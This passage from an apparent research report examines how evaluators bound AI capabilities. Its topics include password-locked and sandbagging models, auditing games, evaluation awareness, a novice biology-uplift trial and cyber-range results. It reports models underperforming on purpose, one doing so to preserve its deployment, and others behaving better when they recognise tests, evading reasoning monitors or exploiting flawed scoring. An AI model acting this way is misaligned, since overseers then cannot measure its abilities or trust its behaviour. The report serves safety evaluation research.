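Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for misuse. Attackers also have to draw out a model's abilities, so evaluators only need to be better at this than the attackers are. Evaluators can have advantages, such as access to a version without safety training and the ability to fine-tune it. These advantages disappear if attackers get the weights. Evaluators may also be unable to match a hostile state, whose abilities are secret. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart thought that evaluators weren't meeting these conditions and were very likely to overlook important threats or draw out too little of a model's ability.

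This exception covers much of what developers' thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks require. A developer only has to show that the relevant attackers couldn't get dangerous help from its model with the money, skill and methods they are likely to have.

Evaluators should state the computing budget for which a bound of this kind holds. To support the bound, they test the model with increasing amounts of computing power and measure how its success rate changes. Suppose a model succeeds on 2% of attempts with 1 million tokens, 4% with 10 million and 6% with 100 million. If each tenfold increase continues to add two percentage points, an attacker would need about ten million times the largest budget tested to reach 20%. This would be a convincing limit on what most attackers could do with the model.

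AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with the security company Irregular, found that evaluators need large budgets to see what recent models can do. If scores are still rising quickly at the largest budget tested, evaluators can't claim an upper limit for much larger budgets. Even if scores level off with one scaffold, a better scaffold could produce a different curve. But Barnett and Thiergart note that if a model isn't much better than human experts, a well-funded group may find it easier to do the work itself than to spend heavily on elicitation.

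Another reply is to accept that an upper bound can't be certain and to give a probability instead. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) work out mathematically when a limited number of tests can support a claim about a much larger set of tasks. Their results are encouraging for claims about average performance but discouraging for claims that must hold in every case.

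For averages, the number of tests depends on how much the settings have in common. Let m be the number of settings, such as different types of computer network, ε the error that evaluators will accept, and δ the chance that they miss it. The number of tests needed is at most proportional to:

(1 + V) × log(m ÷ δ) ÷ ε²

V measures how far the settings differ from the single mixture of tasks that best represents them all. If V stays the same and δ is 5%, increasing the number of settings from 10 to 1,000 less than doubles the number of tests needed. If the settings have nothing in common, the number of tests rises about a hundredfold, because evaluators have to test each setting separately.

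Claims about every case are different because a model's failures may all lie in a small region that nobody tests. For example, a system might accept about a trillion different inputs and give wrong answers on one unbroken stretch of 275,000 of them. Evaluators who run a million tests without knowing where the stretch is have at most a one in four chance of finding it, so they will usually see a perfect score. Wu and colleagues prove that no way of choosing the tests avoids this problem in general, even for quite simple systems.

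Their theorem concerns hidden failures, but the same reasoning should apply to hidden abilities. A model that fails a million dangerous requests might still succeed on a small group of requests that evaluators never tried. This supports Barnett and Thiergart, though it matters less for misuse. In the example, only about one input in four million is in the stretch, so an attacker searching blindly would have as much trouble finding it as the evaluators did. It is more worrying for a widely used model, because if people sent it a billion random inputs, about 250 would fall in the stretch without anyone looking for it.

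Real models are also more regular than the systems in the proof. A model that can do a task can usually still do it when the wording changes slightly, so a test result applies to more than the exact input tested. Wu and colleagues give an example of a mathematical system so regular that any error affects half of its inputs, so a few random tests would find it. They expect their negative result to extend to neural networks but haven't proved that it does.

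The positive result assumes that evaluators know in advance which tasks matter and that nobody modifies the model, but attackers can choose unexpected tasks and may be able to fine-tune the model. Evaluators can therefore use the result to work out how many tests they need, but only after they have settled the first three steps of the upper-bound argument by other means.

Nazeri and colleagues make a narrower contribution, a new method that steers a model toward harmful answers and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. The total is a guaranteed lower bound on the chance of harm for one prompt. They still get their upper limits from ordinary sampling, so the method makes it easier to prove that a danger exists but doesn't help rule one out.

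A third approach uses a few long, well-supported attempts instead of many short ones. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving agents real projects and letting people help with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a check that the user is human. Experts then read the records to see what the agent did.

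In the first trial, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded after five human interventions. Four were due to Apple's rules or a software crash, and one was needed because the agent couldn't find login details it already had. The agent would have failed a benchmark that allowed no help. The trial cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and most of the rest was spent checking whether Apple had finished its review.

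Kapoor and colleagues say that such trials help find the "upper bound" of what agents can do, by which they mean the best performance anyone has demonstrated. In this report's terms, that is a lower bound. It is valuable as an early warning, because abilities that now require help and a generous budget may soon become cheap and common.

Failures in these trials are harder to draw conclusions from. A single failed run is statistically compatible with a success rate of up to 95%, and three failures with a rate of up to 63%. Running 300 trials would usually be too expensive. Anthropic's agents built a compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run) in a similar project that cost about $20,000, so 300 attempts would cost about $6 million.

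But a well-supported failure provides more information than the count alone. If experts removed every incidental obstacle and the agent still couldn't form a workable plan, a better scaffold is less likely to help it succeed than if it had run out of tokens one step from the end. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing the full records along with the costs, which would let other teams look for a fix the original evaluators missed. If several skilled teams tried and none succeeded, the case for an upper bound would be much stronger, at least for the methods and budgets they had used.

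## Models that hold back or recognise a test

Even several skilled teams could miss a dangerous ability if the model were deliberately hiding it. This behaviour is called sandbagging, and it makes an upper bound on the model's ability too low. Suppose a model can break into 60% of a set of practice networks but holds back and succeeds on only 20%. Its developer concludes that it is safely below a threshold of 50%. More runs won't correct the mistake, because the model holds back every time.

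Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, causes a different error. Suppose another model does its best and scores the full 60%. Evaluators then test whether it would attack a network without permission. It recognises the test and attacks in only 1% of runs, but in ordinary use it would attack in 10% of similar situations. The evaluators have measured the model's ability correctly but underestimated its rate of unauthorised attacks by a factor of ten.

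Holding back and recognising a test can each occur without the other. A model trained to do badly at hacking may do so whether or not it recognises a test, and a model that recognises a test may still try its hardest. The combination is especially worrying because a model could then hold back only when it recognises a test of a dangerous ability.

*Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, compares a model in a dangerous-capability evaluation to a test-taker that, unlike most human ones, may have reasons to get a low score. Anthropic's 2026 risk report suggests that a model might underperform to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. People could also instruct a model to underperform.

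### Password-locked models

Researchers can't easily check a method for finding hidden abilities on an ordinary model, because nobody knows what the model can really do. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) solved this by hiding an ability themselves. They trained a model on a strong model's answers to prompts that contained a password and a much weaker model's answers to prompts that didn't. The trained model did well when it saw the password and imitated the weak model otherwise.

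The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password. One way to express the result is:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) ÷ (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 10% when locked, 60% with the password and 50% after elicitation, the method has recovered 80% of the hidden ability.

The 2024 experiments used small open models and tasks such as writing code, solving math problems and answering multiple-choice questions. When the answers were long, training the model on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Training on one kind of problem could also unlock other abilities, including ones that the researchers had locked with a different password.

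Reinforcement learning often worked when the researchers had only poor demonstrations but could recognise a good answer. Training the model to imitate those demonstrations was less effective and left it below its full ability, however many it saw. This seriously limits the use of imitation on frontier models, because people may be unable to demonstrate a task that the model does better than they can.

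### The auditing games

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the problem harder by hiding which models were locked. AISI and its collaborators set up a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging. Cedar held back on many kinds of test, and Oak only on hacking exercises. Both imitated a real, smaller model so that their mistakes looked natural. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages, to cause false alarms.

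The blue team had to find the sandbaggers. In the first phase, it had 160 working hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use "deception probes", which are simple classifiers that detect patterns inside a model associated with dishonest statements. The team was right about only one of the five models, while coin tosses would have got 2.5 right on average. It put the chance that Cedar was sandbagging at 25% and called it the only model fit for release, but gave all three honest models more than 90%. One of those was a copy of a small model with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected more from a model of that size, so the model's ordinary mistakes looked suspicious.

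In the second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could train the models. For each test it tried, it trained a suspect on one correct answer from a stronger model, but it had no time to train one of the honest models. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team became 96% confident that Cedar was sandbagging. The team ran out of time before it could try this on the hacking exercises, and its confidence about Oak fell from 93% to 49%. In the end, it judged two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues later found that the same training would have raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 percentage points.

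The table includes results from the contest and from the analysis afterwards.

| Method | Cedar (held back broadly) | Oak (held back on hacking only) | Honest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Found nothing suspicious | Found some suspicious failures | Many false alarms |
| Changing the prompt | Little gain | 8-point gain | Some gains larger than Cedar's |
| Deception probes | Correctly indicated deception | No useful signal | False alarms from odd habits |
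| Training on one correct answer from the same test | Recovered the full ability | Recovered the full ability | Gains on some tests |
| Training on answers from other tests | Large gains on most tests | Not useful | Some gains |

Training the models not to refuse requests recovered nothing from either sandbagger.

Although the blue team lost, the results are fairly encouraging for upper bounds, because evaluators need only a model's score with any sandbagging removed and don't have to know whether it was sandbagging. For example, training raised an honest model's score on hard science questions by 10 points, which misled the blue team. An evaluator setting an upper bound should use the higher score anyway, since an attacker who could train the model might get the same gain.

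But the new score can be too high. In a tic-tac-toe test, the opponent always responded the same way, so a model could win every game by copying the demonstration. Oak's gain of about 35 points was also much larger than the 13 points it gained from the password, so the size of a gain doesn't show how much a model was holding back.

Training a model on one correct answer could be a quick check when its score looks suspiciously low. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi notes that OpenAI's new models did slightly worse on some of the company's biology tests, and worries that they could be sandbagging. The drop could also be chance or a real loss of skill. If training on one correct answer raised the score a lot, the original score would be useless as an upper bound on the model's ability, whatever caused the drop.

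### Whether real sandbaggers would be harder to unlock

The main objection, which Taylor and colleagues accept, is that a password lock may be easier to remove than sandbagging that a model develops on its own. Researchers trained the locked behaviour into the model, so a little more training may undo it. A model with its own reason to hold back might adapt to attempts to draw out its ability.

One version of the objection is that the lock is weak only because researchers add it at the end, after the model has learned the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this by locking some models from the start of training, and got broadly similar results. But this test used a toy task, and the models had no aims that would lead them to resist.

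The objection is stronger for reinforcement learning than for training on demonstrations. Reinforcement learning can only reward successes that the model produces. Enough attempts will provide something to reward if a model that is holding back still succeeds occasionally, but not if it never succeeds. Demonstrations avoid this problem by showing the model the correct answer, but somebody has to be able to write them.

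The contest may have been unusually hard for methods that rely on reading transcripts, because Cedar and Oak had learned to give weak answers without reasoning about why. A model that decides for itself to hold back may write down its plan. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a case from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, in which Meta's Muse Spark named Apollo and METR in its reasoning, called some scenarios "classic alignment honeypots" and sandbagged to preserve its deployment.

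Evaluators can't count on such openness. METR measured how well four models could follow instructions about what to write in their reasoning. The models averaged only 2.9%, but a small amount of training raised this to 8.8%. According to OpenAI's assessment, quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

Real sandbagging may also be selective, like Oak's. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) cites results in which models did worse when a test seemed to be about safety than when it seemed to be about ability. If so, evaluators can't rely on training with harmless tasks to bring out a model's full ability at a dangerous one, since training on other tests didn't work on Oak. They would need a demonstration of the dangerous task or of a very close proxy.

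The contest involved only one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice round, so it can't give a reliable success rate for any method. Researchers could test the objection better by taking a model that already sandbags without a password, as Muse Spark did, and checking whether one demonstration raises its score. They wouldn't know the model's true ability, but a large gain would at least show that the method can work outside password-locked models.

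### What gives a test away

METR's November study, *Measuring alignment eval tells*, examines whether models recognise tests. Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had investigator agents explore 19 alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as intended, and 36 capability evaluations. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. The models often noticed that an environment looked fake or that a task was a honeypot, a planted opportunity to misbehave.

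A model that can tell alignment tests from capability tests could behave well in the alignment tests and still get its full score in the capability tests. The capability score would then be accurate, but the alignment result would be too reassuring. To hide an ability from evaluators and still use it elsewhere, a model would have to tell tests from real work, which is a different skill.

OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the test runs with similar real situations in anonymised records from Codex. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models mentioned being in a test in 57% to 84% of test runs, depending on the model, and in 5% to 24% of real cases. The models can often tell tests from real work, but they make a fair number of mistakes.

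Anthropic's figures show evaluation awareness rising from one model to the next. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal state examines transcripts of simulated situations, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 32% of transcripts scored 6 or more for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

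These figures include awareness that the model never puts into words, which a search of its written reasoning would miss. Even so, Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more often than it can detect. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic doesn't say whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Without this information, readers can't tell how far to adjust the results of Anthropic's alignment tests.

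Outside evaluators have already found it hard to draw conclusions from tests that a model may recognise. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo said it couldn't properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6, partly because of the model's evaluation awareness. METR rated itself "Uncertain" on the claim that the same model couldn't hide misaligned goals, partly because artificial honeypots reveal less when a model can recognise them.

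### How much recognition changes behaviour

One worry is that models behave better when they know they are being tested, and some experiments support this. Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the awareness themselves.

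OpenAI found the opposite in its six models, which all respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. A model's belief about what the test measured seemed to matter more than whether it noticed the test. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they mistook the warning for an attack. OpenAI matched the tests to real cases only approximately, so some of the gap between the tests and real use could come from differences in the tasks.

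In other cases, suspecting a test seems to make little difference. *Trilemma* (2026) put AI agents in situations where honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task conflicted. Of 140 agents whose deception the researchers analysed in detail, 41 suspected a test, and they were no more or less deceptive than the rest. A sample of that size could easily miss a moderate effect.

Evaluators therefore can't correct every alignment score by the same amount. They could try to measure the effect of recognising a test by telling a model that it is in real use, but the model may not believe them. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told this still estimated a 15% to 55% chance that they were being tested. Text written in the style of an AI researcher raised the estimate further. Evaluators can avoid this problem by comparing test results with records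 of real use, but usually only the developer has those records.

Test scores can still be useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that did better on the test of warnings also tended to do better in real use, but this evidence comes from only six models. OpenAI expects the tests to need constant improvement, because an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next.

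A small experiment can show whether a new model has become more sensitive to being in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a honeypot task, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 took a forbidden shortcut in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. For Fable 5.2, the rate fell from 34% to 7% when the line was added.

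peralice also ran Fable 5.2 on an ordinary coding task that happened to have flaws in its scoring. The model exploited them, although it had hardly ever cheated on most of the honeypots. The honeypots had made it look much more honest than Claude Opus 5.5, but peralice thinks the two exploit weak scoring about equally often. This was a couple of days' work and peralice calls it very tentative, but other researchers could repeat the comparison on a larger set of ordinary tasks with known flaws.

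## Ruling dangers in or out in biology and cyber attack

The most realistic proxy evaluators have for a biological attack is a laboratory trial with volunteers. For a cyberattack, it is a practice network that the model attacks on its own.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Until early 2025, developers could cite low scores on biology tests as evidence that their models weren't dangerous. They could no longer do so once models began to outscore experts. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But the high scores didn't prove that the models were dangerous, because a model that answers an expert's questions well may still be little help to a beginner at a laboratory bench.

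In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and gave participants goals but no instructions. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The trial ran for eight weeks from June to August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

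The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

AI may still have helped with parts of the work. On 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the internet group. On growing cells, one of the central tasks, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the internet group, and did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect, although the estimated probability of some benefit is 85.5%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned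 analysis would be.

### What the null result can exclude

Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The actual rates were so low that the trial had little statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists.

The researchers used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that luck alone would put at least as many of the successes in the AI group as they observed. They required a probability below 5%. With five successes in the internet group, 12 in the AI group would have given 6.4%, and 13 would have given 4.1%. The AI group therefore needed 13 successes, a success rate of 17%, which is more than two and a half times the internet group's rate.

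Even if AI had raised the true success rate to 17%, the AI group would have had fewer than 13 successes about half the time. The true rate had to be higher than 17% for the group to reach 13 reliably. The table accounts for chance variation in both groups and assumes a true success rate of 6.6% without AI.

| True success rate with AI | Compared with no AI | Chance that the trial detects the effect |
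|---|---|---|
| 13% | 2 times | about 30% |
| 20% | 3 times | about 70% |
| 21% to 22% | just over 3 times | 80% |
| 26% | 4 times | about 95% |

Hong and colleagues calculated somewhat higher chances of detection, 36% for a doubling of the odds of success and 73% for a tripling. On either calculation, the trial would probably have missed a doubling. It would have needed about 280 people in each group, nearly four times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting one.

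The confidence interval shows which effects the data exclude, whereas power describes what the trial was likely to find before it began. For the main outcome, the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a doubling but not a tripling. The same counts also give the likelihood ratios a forecaster needs. If each hypothesis is given the base rate that best fits the counts, the counts are about 2.6 times as likely if AI makes no difference as if it doubles the success rate, and about 7 times as likely as if it triples the rate.

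The trial was therefore most informative for the many people who had expected a large effect. Experts and superforecasters had predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, reports that the results surprised many experts. According to METR, some people lowered their estimates of the risk.

### Whether the trial understates the danger

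Luca Righetti of METR, who helped run the trial, doesn't know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world. The participants may not have used the models as effectively as they could have. For example, 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph might help a model identify what went wrong. Outsiders may also need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. On the other hand, Hong and colleagues found that people who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells.

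Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. Because these conditions were favorable, the results can support an argument for an upper bound, but only for novices using models from mid-2025.

Beginners seem to gain much more from AI when working on a computer than in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet, and even experts, on tasks relevant to biosecurity. Manual skill could explain much of the difference between the studies. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy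 from a video than from text.

The 5.2% result may also no longer apply. Companies released four new frontier models while the trial was running, and the time horizon of the best models has since grown from a few hours to about a work week.

Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check whether benchmarks still predict how much models help people in practice. He would accept the gaps between trials only for models that a developer can restrict later if a trial finds a problem, which rules out models with published weights. The trial cost $1.9 million, which falls between the estimated costs of two leading biology benchmarks ($0.4 million and $2.9 million), and adding another model costs little once the participants are in place. Staff are harder to find than money, since a team of four worked on this trial for more than a year. He also wants companies to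 have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed, because good ones take months to develop.

Evaluators of new models usually have much less time. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an independent assessment of one of OpenAI's latest models. SecureBio got access on 26 October, reported its first findings four days later, and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. The three weeks between access and release were too short for an eight-week trial, even if the volunteers had been ready at the start.

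SecureBio used benchmarks instead, and tested a version of the model without biological safeguards. It found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in ability. This is useful evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is not much more dangerous than its predecessor, but it can't show how much either model would help a novice in a laboratory. The quick test gave clearer evidence about safeguards. An early version with the outer filters switched off rarely refused one type of dangerous request, and OpenAI supplied a corrected version after SecureBio reported the problem.

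### Practice networks

Evaluators call a practice network of this kind a cyber range. It tests whether the model can connect many steps across several machines, unlike an isolated hacking exercise. In one of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, the model starts with access to a simulated company network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones, so a failed run still shows how far the model got.

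AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported soon afterwards that GPT-5.5 had completed it in 2 of 10. The table adds AISI's later results, including results on a second range, Cooling Tower, which represents industrial systems, and on Zero Energy, a newer and harder range.

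| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None (16 of 32 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later reported as 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
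| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Small differences in the table could easily be luck. If two equally good versions of a model succeeded nine times in 20 runs between them, a given version would get at least six of the nine successes almost one time in five. The change from never completing a range to completing it every time is much too large to be luck.

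### How fast cyber ability is growing

AISI also measures time horizons on a set of shorter hacking tasks, using an 80% success rate and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Leaving out any one model keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5 months. That estimate is close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates from METR's software tasks, which suggests that the two skills are improving at about the same pace.

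Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond the trend. AISI had put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes. Mythos Preview, which came out little more than six months later, completed all six tasks that take a person at least eight hours, on every attempt. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes almost five doublings, which would take about 23 months at the February rate. This comparison exaggerates the acceleration if Sonnet 4.5 was behind the best models of its time, and it depends on six tasks for which AISI has few human timings. AISI said in May that it couldn't tell whether the two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

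These tasks are now saturated, so AISI has to rely on cyber ranges to test the latest models. The ranges show that a model can complete a particular attack but give no doubling time.

### What the ranges leave out

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no active defenders, no defensive software, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI still listed these gaps in July. They matter because even a small risk of detection at each step adds up over a long attack. Suppose each step of a 32-step attack has a 5% chance of alerting a security team that would end it. A model that performs every step perfectly would then succeed 19% of the time (0.95³²). With a 10% risk at each step, it would succeed about 3% of the time.

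Zero Energy, a cyber range that AISI reported on 1 December, fills some of the gaps. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a secured company network with no deliberately planted way in, so a model had to find a weakness that the designers didn't know about. Earlier ranges had planted routes. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design and that the network ran automated protection software. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

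Twelve successes in 12 runs give a firm lower bound. If the model's true success rate were below 78%, it would have a less than 5% chance of succeeding every time. However, this bound applies only to the test conditions, which were easier than AISI had intended. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error let the models start with access to internal systems, though without login details. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards.

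Zero Energy still has no security team, human or AI, to detect and respond to attacks. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh says the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, but he also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The lack of a security team in the test is some reassurance for a bank with a round-the-clock team, but not for a small company without one.

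AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is true of the models' ability in this type of network, since a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human helper could improve their performance. But their success rate against a well-defended organisation could be lower.

The range took five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. A range with an active security team would probably take longer to build, so AISI would need to start well before models can beat the current one. AISI plans further versions of Zero Energy, with stronger isolation and separate starting points inside and outside the network.

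### "Reached", "not reached" and "cannot rule out"

A developer that has run tests like these must decide whether its model has crossed a threshold. If it says the model has, it claims a lower bound on the model's capabilities, and if it says the model hasn't, it claims an upper bound. If it says it "cannot rule out" a crossing, it claims neither bound, which makes this wording the least informative for a forecaster. A developer could use it whether it thought the chance of a crossing was 10% or 90%, so publishing the probability would help.

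OpenAI has used all three in cybersecurity. It rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, meaning the model had not reached Critical. For GPT-6 Astra, it moved from "cannot rule out" in August to "reached" in September. Zero Energy later gave some independent support for OpenAI's distinction between the two models, since Astra solved the range every time and Sol never did.

OpenAI says it based the September decision on public and private automated benchmarks and expert assessments. Both ways of meeting the Critical threshold require success against hardened systems.

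The outside evidence was less clear-cut. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently discover and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets. Its average success rate on exercises of this kind was 100%, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it was hardly better than Sol at avoiding detection (52% against 51%), and none of its attacks on fully hardened targets succeeded.

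Irregular's finding doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's decision, because a target can be hardened without being fully hardened, and OpenAI had other evidence. But the decision depends on how much protection counts as "hardened", and another company could apply the same wording to the same results and conclude that Astra was below the threshold. Zero Energy strengthens OpenAI's case, because one way to meet the threshold is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal. The models received only an objective, did their own security research and devised new techniques, although in a simulation that nobody was defending.

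OpenAI also classed GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in Irregular's tests the model found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems, but the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. Because of this classification, OpenAI tightened its restrictions, and it acknowledged that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work.

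### Why biological decisions are harder to prove

In cybersecurity, a developer can come close to demonstrating the danger itself. If a model finds a flaw in widely used software, the developer can verify it and report it to the software's owner for repair. No equivalent demonstration is possible for a biological weapon, so developers have to rely on written tests, expert opinion and trials with harmless substitutes. This makes it much harder to prove that a model has reached a dangerous level of biological capability. It also became harder to defend the claim that a model is below that level once models began to outscore experts on the written tests.

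The problem is worst for Anthropic's and OpenAI's upper thresholds, which concern expert-level help with new weapons. Developers can learn almost nothing about these from the trial with novices. An expert already has the manual skills that the novices lacked, and may be much better at spotting a model's mistakes. A model that is of little use to a beginner could therefore still be valuable to an expert, or the expert might already know everything it can offer.

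OpenAI placed its GPT-6.2 models at High for biology and chemistry, the level that concerns help for novices. thezvi, who reviewed the company's evidence, thinks they probably don't deserve the Critical label but isn't sure. A trial with experts would be the natural way to reduce this uncertainty. Righetti thinks such trials are feasible and wants researchers to start piloting them now, but he expects them to be substantially harder to run than trials with novices. Teams of experts are hard to recruit, and success at original research is hard to define. The work could also produce dangerous knowledge, so it would need stricter oversight than a trial that follows established methods.

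## Turning measurements into an estimate of the time left

### The simplest extrapolation

Suppose the danger begins when a model can complete a task that would take a skilled person a work year, or 2,000 hours. On METR's November suite, the best models have a 50% success rate on tasks that take about 40 hours. That horizon would have to grow fiftyfold, which is about 5.6 doublings (log₂ 50). At the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling, this would take 20 months from November 2026, until the summer of 2028. At METR's long-run pace of seven months per doubling, it would take 40 months, until early 2030.

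A forecaster who trusts data from real work more might start from the 16 minutes that Naam calculated for OpenAI's agents at 80% success. Reaching 2,000 hours from there takes 12.9 doublings, which would take 46 months at the recent pace or 90 months at the slower one.

The table adds two other required horizons and another starting point, 2.2 hours, which is the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time. Each cell gives the months left if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, then if it doubles every seven.

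| Starting horizon | Work month (167 hours) | Work year (2,000 hours) | Three work years (6,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (METR's tasks, 50% success) | 7 or 14 | 20 or 40 | 26 or 51 |
| 2.2 hours (OpenAI's real tasks, 50%) | 22 or 44 | 35 or 69 | 41 or 80 |
| 16 minutes (OpenAI's real tasks, 80%) | 33 or 65 | 46 or 90 | 52 or 101 |

If the horizon doubles every seven months instead of every 3.6, the 20-month estimate grows by 19 months. Starting from METR's 40 hours, raising the required horizon from a work month to three work years also adds 19 months. Starting from 16 minutes instead of 40 hours, a horizon 150 times shorter, adds 26 months.

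The choice of success rate alone can change the estimated date by a year. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's first results for that model, a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The two horizons are 3.4 doublings apart, or about 12 months at the recent pace.

Giving the table's 18 figures equal weight produces a crude probability distribution. Its median is about 42 months, or mid-2030, and 14 of the 18 figures lie between 20 and 80 months. The weights are arbitrary, and the range is probably too narrow because every figure assumes a constant doubling time.

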